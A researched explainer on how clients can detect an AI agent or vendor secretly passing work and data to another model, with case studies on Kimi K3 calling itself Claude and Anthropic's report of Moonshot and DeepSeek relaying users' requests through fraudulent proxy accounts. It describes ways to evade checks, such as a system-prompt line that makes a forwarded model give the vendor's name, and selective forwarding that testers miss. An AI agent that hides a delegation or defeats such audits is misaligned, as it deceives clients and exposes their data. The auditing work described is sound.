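# Detecting undisclosed sub-delegation by an AI agent from its inputs and outputs

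## What is undisclosed sub-delegation, and what can the client observe?

Undisclosed sub-delegation occurs when an AI agent accepts a task and passes some or all of it to another model, agent, service or person without telling whoever assigned the task. An AI agent here is a program built around a language model that works through a job in several steps, reading files, calling other software and writing up a result. Human contractors have long subcontracted work, sometimes without saying so, but programs can hand work to each other in a fraction of a second, thousands of times a day.

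For example, a manufacturer sends its supply contracts to a software company, whose agent marks risky clauses and returns a report on each contract. The agent reviews short contracts itself. It forwards long ones to a model run by a different company, then rewrites that model's findings in its own format. The manufacturer gets one bill and a set of reports that all look alike. Nothing in them mentions the second company, which has received the full text of the long contracts, including prices.

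The manufacturer here is the client, the person or organisation that gives the task and sees only what goes in and what comes back. The review agent is the vendor agent, the AI agent that the client deals with and another organisation runs. The company with the other model is the downstream provider, which receives the work that the vendor agent passes on. Law firms and their customers already work in similar chains. Bloomberg Law's *The AI Black Box in Legal Subcontracting* (2025) describes how companies have less control over their sensitive data as it passes to outside lawyers and then to document review vendors, who may in turn rely on AI tools.

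Delegating a task is often sensible. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists four options for an agent with a task: do it alone, give it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, give it to an outside agent it already trusts, or try a new one. Each option has its own expected cost and degree of confidence. The problem in the contract example is that the client wasn't told about the delegation. Disclosure can also be partial. A vendor may list its suppliers in its terms without saying which contracts went to which supplier. The client then knows that a downstream provider exists, but knows almost as little about any particular contract as a client who was told nothing.

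Model substitution, a related term, means serving answers from a different model than the one named. It need not involve another company, since a vendor can advertise a large model and quietly run a smaller one of its own. Sub-delegation can also occur without substitution, as when a vendor that never named its model forwards every contract to another company.

### Five arrangements that look alike from outside

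The client receives the report from the same address and in the same format however the vendor agent handles the contract. At least five different arrangements could produce this report, and they differ in who ends up with the contract's text.

| What the vendor agent does | Who holds the contract text afterwards |
|---|---|
| Calls an ordinary tool, such as a date calculator or a search engine | The vendor alone, if the tool runs on its own machines; otherwise the tool's operator also holds whatever the agent put in the query |
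| Passes the contract to a sub-agent inside the same vendor | The vendor alone |
| Runs another company's model on rented servers | The vendor and, at least while the job runs, the company that owns the servers; the model's developer only if the terms of use provide for it |
| Sends the contract to another company's agent | The vendor, the other company, and anyone that company uses in turn |
| Gives the contract to a human worker | The vendor, if the worker is an employee; otherwise also the contractor or the platform that supplied the worker |

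The distinction between a tool and a delegate is the least clear. Two technical standards separate them by purpose. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers how an agent uses a tool or resource, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers how one agent delegates work to another (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). Tomašev and colleagues likewise reserve "delegation" for tasks beyond what a simple subroutine would handle. Yet a service that takes in a contract and returns "clause 14 is risky" has done the reviewer's job, whichever protocol carried the request. The sensible test is whether the service exercises the judgement that the client is paying for. By that test, a risk-scoring service is a delegate and a date calculator is a tool.

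An in-house sub-agent meets the definition if the vendor doesn't disclose it, since the work has gone to another agent. Few clients would mind much, because their data has stayed with the vendor.

The phrase "rented servers" covers two situations. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A vendor can run such a model on machines rented from a cloud company, and the developer receives none of the client's data. Other models are proprietary, and customers use them through a cloud company on the developer's conditions. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement for two of its most capable models, describes one such condition, 30-day retention of all traffic on models of that class, on both Anthropic's own platform and third parties' platforms. Anthropic says that it logs all human access to this data, does not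 train on it and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. Even if a vendor promises to erase a client's contracts overnight, copies could still exist for a month.

The row for another company's agent also covers the opening example, in which the other company runs a model on its own service. Whether the recipient is a bare model or an agent with tools doesn't affect who holds the data. Agents may also give parts of a job to people. Tomašev and colleagues expect them to do so where AI is unreliable or the field calls for human judgement, and they point out that people work at different speeds and prices from machines.

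If the contracts contain personal data, Article 28 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company that processes the data for a client to get the client's written authorisation before bringing in another processor. The authorisation can be specific to one provider or general, but if it is general, the company must notify the client of any change of processors.

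The changes a client can detect are a poor match for the changes it cares about. If the vendor swaps one of its own models for another, the wording of the reports may change noticeably even though the client's data stays with the vendor. But if the vendor starts sending contracts to another company that runs the same model, the data goes to a third party without any necessary change in wording.

### What disclosed routing looks like

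Anthropic's handling of Claude Fable 5 is an example of disclosed switching between models. Classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for misuse, check users' requests to the model. At the launch in June 2026, requests that the classifiers flagged as concerning cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or as attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its outputs, went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it would inform users every time, and that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. When the model returned after a suspension under US export controls, Anthropic repeated the promise to inform users in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Because users could see the switches, they could argue about them. Fortune (2026) quoted Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had recently joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

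According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, blocked requests about offensive cybersecurity may now go to Opus 4.8, and those about biology, chemistry and the life sciences to Opus 5. A notice appears in the conversation, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The checks also cover files and search results that the model reads, so a contract for virology services could trigger a switch even if the user's message was harmless.

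Companies that build products on Claude use its API, or application programming interface, the channel through which one program sends requests to another and receives replies. There the switch does not happen by default. The developer has to turn it on, and until then a blocked request simply comes back as a refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* sets out what a developer receives once it is on:

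- The reply has a field naming the model that produced it.
- A marker shows the point at which one model's output gives way to another's.
- A usage record lists each attempt with its own count of text processed, and Anthropic charges any billable attempt at the rates of the model that ran it.
- If the first model declines before writing anything, the wait for the start of a streamed reply includes the time that the declined attempt took.

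A single switch affects the answer, the cost and the response time, but the developer doesn't have to infer the model from these because the reply includes the model's name.

Even so, a reader can miss the switch. Afterward, Anthropic's system may send later turns of the same conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. Those replies carry no handover marker, since no model declined anything on that turn, and only the model field and the usage record show the change. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a news article on attempts to test the model, describes a case from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks. Evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. It switched to Opus 4.8 partway through, and the notice went into a separate log event outside the response, so an evaluator who read only the responses would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

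This disclosure also reaches only the direct customer, whose own clients may not learn of the switch. Suppose the contract-review vendor has built its agent on Fable 5. Anthropic notifies the vendor, but the manufacturer learns of the switch only if the vendor includes the model's name in the report. In Anthropic's case, the request stays with Anthropic, so the switch doesn't change which company holds the data.

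### Why the next hop is out of sight

When the manufacturer's software connects to the vendor, it can check a digital certificate showing that the address belongs to the vendor. That connection ends at the vendor's server. If the server then contacts another company, it opens a new connection that the manufacturer is not part of.

Standards for communication between agents deliberately leave this boundary in place. Google released A2A in April 2025 so that agents from different makers could find one another and exchange tasks. An early version (0.2.1) of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "Opaque Execution" as a guiding principle. Under this principle, agents cooperate on the basis of declared abilities and exchanged information, without having to share their internal thoughts, plans or tools. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a short file with its name, description, address,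 version, skills and login requirements. The card may also name the organisation that provides the agent, but it has no field for that organisation's suppliers.

Version 1.0, which became final in March 2026, changed many technical details but kept the principle. According to Ghumare, the client gets a card, a task number and the task's successive states, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The "working" state covers both an agent that is reading a contract and one that is waiting for someone else to read it.

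The earlier specification describes one situation in which the client learns of another system. If an agent needs extra credentials for a different system partway through a task, it should mark the task "auth-required" and explain what it needs. This helps when the agent must access the client's own document store, for example. But a vendor that pays a downstream provider from its own account already has the credentials, so it has no reason to ask.

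Tomašev and colleagues describe a chain in which agent A delegates to B and B passes part of the task to C. A has a contract with B, and B has one with C, but A has none with C and so has no agreed right to inspect C's work. The three may use different monitoring systems or owe different duties of confidentiality. B may also not want A to know who C is. The paper does not dwell on why, but one possible reason is commercial, since A could then go to C directly.

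The proposed solution is that A should monitor B's monitoring of C. B checks C's work and writes a summary, which might state that the sub-task is complete and give a quality score and the computing time used. B signs the summary cryptographically and sends it to A with its own progress report. A then has to verify both B's own work and whether B checked C's part properly. Since A must be able to trust B's checking, a third party would certify B's procedures. Liability follows the contracts, so if C's mistake costs A money, A claims against B, and B seeks to recover the loss from C. For long chains, the proposal adds "liability firebreaks", where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything downstream or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority.

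This seems a sound way for honest companies to organise subcontracting. It does little for the manufacturer in the example, because every part of it depends on B disclosing C. A vendor that hides its supplier will send a signed report that leaves the supplier out.

The vendor may not have a clear record to give the client either. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) study a company's internal logs, which contain far more information than a client sees. They use "delegation" to mean the authority that a user or service gives an agent, and they find that ordinary logs generally don't show which actions an agent took under which grant of authority. If no field in the log ties an action to a delegation, two incompatible accounts of who authorised what can fit the same log equally well. Adding an identifier is not enough, because an entry without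 one could mean either that no delegation took place or that the recording failed. They propose attaching the delegation information when the action occurs, which only the system's operator can do.

### What reaches the client

The client sees only inputs, outputs and the direct consequences of the agent's actions. Tomašev and colleagues call this black-box monitoring and note that it is common when the agent is a proprietary model or a third party's service. A black-box test is any test that uses only this material, which in the contract example consists of five kinds of evidence.

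Answers are the most plentiful evidence the client has. Models differ in vocabulary, layout, typical mistakes and what they decline to do, and some of these differences may remain after the vendor reformats the answers. A fingerprint is a measurable pattern in outputs or behaviour that differs between models.

Error messages are rarer evidence of sub-delegation but can be more specific. When a hidden service fails, the vendor's software may pass along an error message that is in that service's format or even contains its name.

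A slow reply is some evidence of sub-delegation, because handing off the task adds delay, and a human reader adds much more. But a busy server, a long contract or a safety check also slows a reply.

How much a client can learn from its charges depends on how the vendor bills. Developers usually charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that may be a whole word or only part of one. Different models may use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, so the same contract can produce different token counts. In a sample reply in Anthropic's documentation, a single request counts as 535 input tokens for Fable 5 and 412 for Opus 4.8. These figures are illustrative, but a client could look for this sort of discrepancy. If the vendor charges a flat fee per contract, the client gets no token count to examine.

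The last kind of evidence comes from outside the exchange. If a contract contains a web link and someone opens it, the owner of the web page can log the visit. A client can arrange this with a planted marker, which is unique content placed in an input or on a web page so that its later appearance or use shows where it went. The downstream provider also has records, as Anthropic did when requests to the Chinese AI services Kimi and DeepSeek went to Claude, but a client normally can't see them.

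To judge whether a report differs from the vendor's usual work, the client needs a reference sample to compare it with, meaning outputs that it knows came from the claimed model or agent. The client can collect these from the developer if the model is well known, but a private agent's outputs may be available only from the vendor, whose claim the client is trying to check. Since a model can answer the same question differently each time, the client has to compare two distributions, which are the probabilities that each source gives to each possible output. The total variation distance measures how far apart they are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, and it ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no outputs in common.

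A test's false-positive rate is the share it flags among agents that did all their own work, and its false-negative rate is the share it misses among agents that passed work on. Making a test more sensitive usually lowers the false-negative rate and raises the false-positive rate. A client that means to accuse a supplier of breach of contract will want to keep the false-positive rate especially low.

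The strength of a clue depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is if the agent passed work on than if it did not. If slow replies are equally common in both cases, the ratio is one and a slow reply is not evidence of sub-delegation. An error message containing another company's name may have a very high ratio, unless the vendor uses that company for something harmless, such as storage. The client also has to consider the base rate, which is how common undisclosed sub-delegation is among the agents tested. If it is very rare, even a fairly good test may produce mostly false alarms.

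## What did users and Anthropic each see when Kimi and DeepSeek requests went to Claude?

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its language model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and within days some users noticed that it introduced itself as Claude, Anthropic's model. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Moonshot and another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, had sent some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Such forwarding could explain why K3 called itself Claude, but a model can do that for several other reasons, and nobody who tested K3 in July traced an answer to Anthropic's servers.

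### How often Kimi K3 called itself Claude

The first evidence came from scattered user reports. *On Kimi K3*, thezvi's review of the model, quoted one user who saw it happen about one time in ten.

In a more careful test on 17 July, researchers asked K3 directly who it was ten times, with an empty system prompt. A system prompt is text that comes before the user's first message, and operators often use it to tell a model what name to give. K3 called itself Kimi six times and Claude four times. With only ten answers, the 95% confidence interval for how often it calls itself Claude runs from about 17% to 69%. None of the six other models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese models GLM 5.2 and Qwen3, gave another model's name on this question.

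The effect was gone when the researchers retested the same service on 20 July. K3 called itself Kimi in all ten answers to the direct question, and it called itself Claude in none of 40 answers across four test conditions. The researchers suspected that Moonshot had changed something on its servers. Chance could also explain the difference on the direct question, but that is unlikely. If four of the twenty answers were going to be "Claude" regardless of date, all four would fall in the first ten about one time in 23.

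Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, studied the same behaviour at about the same time, with more samples and with other models as controls. Of K3's 48 answers, 7 (about 15%) identified the model as Claude. None of the 48 answers from a Qwen model or the 48 from a GPT model did, so the behaviour is not common to all recent models. Most of K3's Claude answers came from a single phrasing of the question, which makes the 15% hard to interpret. For example, if a tester used eight phrasings equally often, and one always produced "Claude" while the others never did, the overall rate would be 12.5%. It would be 0% without that phrasing and 100% with that phrasing alone. Differences in wording may explain why the user's estimate and the 17 July result are so far apart.

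Greenblatt also supplied the opening words of K3's answer and let the model continue. K3 then produced dated identifiers such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, which developers use to request a particular version of Claude. The real Claude models don't identify themselves this way.

### Other models also get their names wrong

In an earlier sweep of 102 models, an experimenter sent each one 56 short messages in English and Chinese, such as "What is your name?" or just "hi", with no system prompt. Thirty-eight models gave another model's name at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate, at 77%, followed by Kimi K2.5, a predecessor of K3, at 39%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave another model's name only in Chinese, calling itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. The DeepSeek answer is weak evidence that Anthropic was sending its Chinese-language traffic to DeepSeek.

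A larger follow-up, *who do llms self identify as*, covered 190 models and eight languages. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. Each model gave 320 answers to short questions, enough for even rare errors to show up. A model that gets its name wrong once in 200 answers has about an 80% chance of doing so at least once in 320 answers, but only about a 24% chance in 56. A screenshot of one wrong answer is therefore weak evidence, particularly if the user tried many times to get it.

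The pattern of wrong names is more informative. When Kimi K2, an updated version of K2, and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95% to 100% of the time. Perceptron Mk1, another model in the follow-up, gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but those names covered more than a dozen identities. Perceptron seems to have no settled name, while Kimi's wrong names suggest a particular source. That source could be Claude's text in the training data or Claude itself answering the question.

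The same model can also give wrong names for itself at different rates depending on how it is accessed. Claude Opus 4.8 did so only in Chinese, and significantly more often through Google's Vertex cloud service than through Anthropic's own API. A client comparing a vendor's agent with the developer's own service could therefore find a similar gap even if the vendor uses the model it claims. Leading questions are also a problem because some models agree to names that the tester suggests, and "Are you Qwen?" drew the broadest agreement in the follow-up.

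### How training can transfer a name

A model can pick up another model's name from training text that never mentions that name. In one set of experiments, researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from several well-known models and removed any items that named a model or a laboratory. They briefly trained other models on the rest, then asked each one 22 questions about its identity, eight times each. For comparison, they trained the same models on answers written by people.

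OLMo-3-32B, an open model not yet trained as an assistant, called itself Claude in 2.8% of its answers after training on the human text and in 52.8% after training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4. For Qwen3.5-397B, a finished assistant with an established name, the rate rose from 4.0% to 40.3%. Training on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect on the name OLMo gave.

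The effect probably works through style. The web now holds a lot of text by AI models, much of it labelled with the model's name, so a new model can learn to associate Claude's style with its name. When the researchers rewrote Sonnet 4's answers in crude "caveman" English, the effect almost disappeared in two of the three models they tried. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, 28 of the original 66 percentage points remained, so style may not be the whole explanation.

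Each experiment was run only once, so small differences between models may be noise, but the jump from 2.8% to 52.8% is far too large to be noise. It means that a developer could delete every mention of Claude from its training data and still end up with a model that calls itself Claude. The change may be shallow, though. The Qwen model that had learned to call itself Claude still answered as Qwen does about Taiwan, describing it as an inalienable part of China.

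### Four explanations for the same answer

At least four things could make a model sold as Kimi call itself Claude, or stop doing so: distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), stray text in the training data, request forwarding, and a change to the system prompt. More than one could apply at once.

| Explanation | What a tester should find if it is true |
|---|---|
| The developer trained the model on Claude's outputs | The wrong name appears even when someone runs the model's weights on a private machine. It is usually the same name. |
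| The training data contained stray text by or about Claude | The wrong name again appears on a private machine. Other developers' models, trained on similar web text, make the same mistake. |
| The service forwards some requests to Claude | The wrong name appears through the service but not on a private machine. The forwarded answers resemble Claude's in other ways too. |
| The operator changed the system prompt | The name changes abruptly, with little change in the model's abilities. |

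K3 stopped saying "Claude" between 17 and 20 July, which a new system prompt could explain. The tester's own prompt was empty, but Moonshot could have added one that the tester never saw. A new version of the model, a filter on its replies or an end to forwarding could also explain the change. A new prompt wouldn't explain why K3 said "Claude" before then.

Greenblatt's controls are only mild evidence against the stray-text explanation, because Qwen's developer may have trained its model harder to give the right name. Distillation was already the popular explanation in July, when US officials accused Moonshot of using it to build K3. Researchers replied that the charge lacked evidence, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

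Some simple algebra shows why counting wrong names can't settle the matter. Let f be the share of requests that the service forwards to Claude, c the rate at which Claude gives its own name in those replies, and k the rate at which the vendor's own model calls itself Claude. The tester then sees "Claude" in this share of answers:

f × c + (1 − f) × k

Suppose Claude always gives its own name (c = 1) and 40% of answers name Claude. The service could be forwarding 40% of requests while its own model never calls itself Claude. It could also be forwarding nothing, with its own model calling itself Claude 40% of the time, or forwarding 25% of requests, with its own model making that mistake on 20% of the rest. More samples would measure the 40% more precisely, but they wouldn't separate the share of requests forwarded (f) from the model's error rate (k).

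Nor is c reliably 1. In the 17 July researchers' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself Kimi in ten answers out of ten once a single line in the system prompt told it that it was Kimi. A vendor that adds such a line could forward every request and still pass the test. (K3 itself did slightly worse with the same line, calling itself Claude once in ten.)

The strength of a wrong name as evidence depends on k, the rate at which the vendor's own model calls itself Claude. If Kimi K2.5's high rate of wrong names came entirely from its own weights, an answer of "Claude" would be less than three times as probable from a forwarded request as from an ordinary one. The same answer from Greenblatt's Qwen model would be stronger evidence. That model never claimed to be Claude in 48 answers, so its true rate is probably below about 7%, and the answer would be about 14 or more times as probable from a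 forwarded request. But the client must know k for the model as the vendor currently runs it, and an update can change k.

Running K3's weights privately is a better test, and Moonshot promised to publish them by 27 July. If K3 outputs "Claude" as often when run privately as it did through the service, forwarding isn't needed to explain the name. The service could still have forwarded other requests.

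Two details from the July studies are evidence against forwarding, at least for the answers that the researchers collected. First, if Claude had been writing K3's replies, they should not have contained the dated identifiers, because the real Claude models don't produce them. Training on records labelled with those identifiers would explain them better, although they also turn up in public code. Second, in a set of scenarios that tempted models to lie, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened its honest answers with phrases like "I want to be direct with you" 88% of the time, while K3 did so 11% of the time. This comparison is a crude version of the statistical tests of answers, and it would miss forwarding to a version of Claude with different habits.

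### What Anthropic reported in September

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a report with a section on distillation by seven Chinese developers. According to Anthropic, three of them, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, fed their own users' conversations into Claude. Moonshot and DeepSeek also showed users Claude's answers, but Xiaomi apparently did not.

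Anthropic says that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, the vast majority to Opus, one of Claude's larger versions. Users saw Claude's replies and believed that Kimi had written them. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges to train its own models. The traffic went through a proxy network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of them apparently in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic restricts access from China, and proxy services get around this by opening accounts with false identities and stolen or fake cards, or by using stolen API keys.

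If Moonshot had spread the requests evenly, each account would have sent about 56 in ten days, or fewer than six a day, which is a light load for a single account. Anthropic would have had to link the accounts before the traffic looked like one company's customer service.

The relayed requests contained material that the users were very unlikely to have knowingly sent to an American company. One user, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another user, an engineer building an internal system for a large state-owned company, sent code and working passwords from several Chinese firms.

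DeepSeek was more selective. Anthropic says DeepSeek searched incoming requests for text that identified certain coding tools, including Anthropic's own Claude Code and the independent OpenCode. These tools, also called harnesses, let a model read files and run commands on a programmer's computer. DeepSeek tagged the users it found this way and relayed requests from some of them to Claude Opus. The affected users included an employee of a Chinese technology company analysing internal documents about the company's main AI programme, and an IT operator working with data from a Russian government agency.

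Most outside tests would miss this kind of selective forwarding. A suspicious customer who typed questions into DeepSeek's website would have reached DeepSeek's own model, however many times they repeated the test. Even a customer who tested through the right tool might not have been among the users DeepSeek selected. Asking the model its name would be especially unhelpful in a coding tool, because the tool supplies its own system prompt, which may name a model, and most models in the July tests accepted whatever name the prompt gave them.

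Anthropic describes a different practice at Xiaomi, whose MiMo models answered users themselves. Xiaomi saved the conversations and later replayed them to Claude to produce training data. Anthropic found no indication that Xiaomi served Claude's answers to its users. Most of the replaying began when a free trial of one MiMo model was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial partly to collect conversations. The replayed requests contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages.

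MiMo had already answered Xiaomi's users before their data reached another company, so strictly speaking Xiaomi did not delegate their tasks. Replaying a finished conversation doesn't change its wording, errors or response time, so no test of the answers could reveal the replay.

### Relayed requests and the distillation totals

The numbers in the report that are much larger than 300,000 are totals for whole distillation campaigns. They include both forwarded customer requests and requests that the developers wrote themselves to collect Claude's outputs.

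| Developer | User requests sent to Claude | Did users see Claude's answers? | Whole distillation campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 in one ten-day period | Yes | Over 23 million exchanges, May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | No separate count | Yes, for selected users of coding tools | Over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | No separate count | Apparently not | Over 400,000 exchanges in 20 days of March and April 2026 |

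Moonshot's relayed requests come to about 1.3% of its campaign total. The share may be higher, because Anthropic presents the ten days as one instance and gives no figure for the rest of the period. Xiaomi's 400,000 can't all be counted as replayed conversations, because the company also used Claude for jobs such as grading answers.

Some news coverage conflated the two kinds of number. *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic’s Claims* (Dellinger, 2026) says that Anthropic accused the labs of sending millions of user inputs, and gives the counts as 23 million and 12.1 million. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) describes all seven developers as relaying customer requests. But Anthropic says the largest campaign, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, consisted of attempts to harvest Claude's reasoning, and it does not accuse Alibaba of serving Claude's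 answers to Alibaba's customers.

These figures don't show how likely it was that a particular Kimi or DeepSeek request went to Claude, because Anthropic could count only the requests that reached it, not the total the two services handled. They are therefore not much help in estimating a base rate for hidden delegation.

### What Anthropic could see and what it did not publish

Anthropic could see the requests arriving at Claude, which users could not. It could read and count them, see which model they asked for, and look for links among thousands of accounts. A Kimi customer saw only the reply, which came from Kimi's usual address. Anthropic could detect the forwarding only after receiving the customer's text, by which point the text had already been exposed.

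Anthropic could see much less of what happened on the customers' side. It says it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers about the rerouting, although it also calls the forwarding silent and says that the engineer had no way of knowing. It states that DeepSeek relayed exchanges without informing its customers, but then says only that those customers were likely unaware. A vendor's customers and terms of service are better sources on whether it disclosed its forwarding than the logs of the company that received the requests.

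Receiving a customer's text also doesn't prove that the customer saw Claude's answer. To Anthropic, a live request from a Kimi user could look much the same as a saved one replayed a week later. The next message in the conversation could show that the user saw the answer, if it replies to something only Claude had written. Anthropic could have used this to tell Moonshot's practice from Xiaomi's, but it doesn't say whether it did.

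The published account of the Moonshot case leaves out most of what an outsider would need to check it. It gives no sample requests, account identifiers or dates for the ten days, and it doesn't explain how Anthropic tied the accounts to Moonshot or learned what appeared on users' screens. The account of the DeepSeek case doesn't explain how Anthropic knew about a search for text strings that would have run on DeepSeek's own servers. In the same report, Anthropic lists the web domains, a network address and the app names behind a fraudulent dating business. It may have good reasons to treat the developers' cases differently, such as protecting the users or its detection methods, but readers have to rely on Anthropic's word.

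Anthropic's attribution most needs outside checking. Anthropic says it links the campaigns to particular developers with high confidence. It also reports that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and that proxy operators often save their customers' exchanges and sell them. So on such a network, you can't tell which company is behind a request from the account it came through, and the text of a conversation may have passed through several parties. The volume and contents of the traffic could still make the attribution secure, and Anthropic can judge that far better than outsiders can.

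Anthropic also competes with Kimi and DeepSeek, and it gains if their customers come to doubt who is reading their data or whose model is answering. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, relays a Bloomberg interview with Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research. Klein said that Anthropic uses distillation itself to improve its models, but that unauthorised distillation lets competitors shorten their research and charge less. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to want the underlying records, but it doesn't make the specific claims false. Some of what Anthropic disclosed was unflattering, including that thousands of fraudulent accounts had got past its controls.

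K3 called itself Claude in July, and Anthropic's total for Moonshot covers May to July. This overlap is not evidence that Claude wrote any of the answers that testers collected, and Anthropic doesn't say which Kimi models the relayed requests were meant for.

### The companies' responses and the Chinese inquiry

Moonshot declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about the accusations, and DeepSeek did not reply to a request sent outside office hours, according to 林. Stan reported that neither company had commented publicly by 22 September.

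In the Chinese government's best-known rebuttal, the commerce ministry dismissed US officials' allegations of industrial-scale distillation as baseless in fact and law. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) quotes that rebuttal beneath a headline about a different allegation, Anthropic's claim that Chinese models leaked user data to Claude. The Associated Press carried the ministry's response on 9 September, the day before Anthropic published its report, so it can't have been a denial that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their customers' requests.

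According to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which cites people with knowledge of the matter, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is investigating whether sensitive user data from Moonshot and DeepSeek reached Claude. It summoned all seven developers that Anthropic had named, then quickly concentrated on these two because of the examples in Anthropic's report. It is not focusing on Alibaba, which ran by far the largest distillation campaign. This suggests that the regulator cares more about where Chinese users' data went than about how Chinese companies trained their models.

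The regulator could also ask for the routing records on Moonshot's and DeepSeek's servers, which neither the customers nor Anthropic can inspect. Those records should show which requests were sent to Claude, when, and whether Claude's replies went back to users. Stan reported that, by 22 September, officials had questioned staff at both companies but had not decided on any penalty.

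## Can tests of an agent's answers show that another model wrote them?

Asking a model its name is a weak test, since one line in a system prompt can change the answer. It is harder to disguise the words a model chooses, the obscure facts it gets wrong and the tools it picks, and researchers have built statistical tests on all of these. In controlled trials, the tests usually detect when a service has swapped one model for a quite different one. They do worse when the substitute is a compressed copy of the claimed model or handles only some of the requests, and there is little evidence that they work on a vendor agent's finished reports.

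To check whether a service runs the model it claims, a tester can compare the service's answers with a reference sample from that model. This can show that the two sources differ without showing which model wrote the suspect answers. To find out which of many known models wrote them, the tester can collect answers from every candidate, train a classifier to tell them apart and then give it the suspect answers. LLMmap, a classifier that several audits have used, can distinguish 42 model versions by their answers to eight questions, according to *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). If the true model isn't among the candidates, a classifier may name the most similar candidate instead.

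### Comparing two sets of answers

Statisticians call the comparison a two-sample test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied it to companies that host Meta's Llama models. Llama's weights are public, so the researchers could run the genuine model themselves and use its answers as the reference. Their test has five steps:

1. Choose prompts. For the main experiments they took 25 random snippets of Wikipedia in five languages and asked for a continuation of each.
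2. Sample both sources. Each source answers every prompt about ten times under the same settings, which gives 250 answers per source. One answer per prompt would not show how much a source varies.
3. Score the similarity of pairs of answers to the same prompt, by counting the positions at which both have the same character.
4. Compute a distance. Add the average similarity between two reference answers to the average similarity between two suspect answers, then subtract twice the average similarity between a reference answer and a suspect one. The result is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It is close to zero if the two sources behave identically.
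5. Find a p-value by permutation. Pool the answers, shuffle them, split them at random into two groups and compute the distance again. After a thousand shuffles, the p-value is the share that gave a distance at least as large as the real one. If it falls below a level chosen in advance, often 0.05, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose the only prompt is a contract clause and the only possible answers are "risky" and "safe". The genuine model answers "risky" 80% of the time and the suspect 50% of the time. Let two answers score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Two answers from the genuine model match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two from the suspect with probability 0.5, and one from each with probability 0.5. The distance is therefore 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. The total variation distance between the same two sources is 0.3.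 Long answers almost never match exactly, so the researchers counted matching characters instead.

A test's power is its chance of detecting a difference that exists. In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against two modest changes: quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely, and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. It detected full swaps among 13 models more reliably, catching every swap in every trial except within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75% for some pairs.

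Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) at nine companies in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. To allow for honest variation, they flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of Meta's weights at both of two common precisions. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded that company. The researchers disclose this and state that no audited company saw the results before publication.

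A flag in this audit means that an endpoint's answers differ from what Meta's weights produce, which doesn't show that another company's model wrote them. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the genuine weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. Yet the sample answers look like Llama's with less variety, which a changed sampling setting could produce.

### One answer per prompt

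A dishonest provider could notice when a tester sends the same odd prompt ten times, and send those requests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that reduces this risk because it needs only one answer per prompt and works on ordinary user requests.

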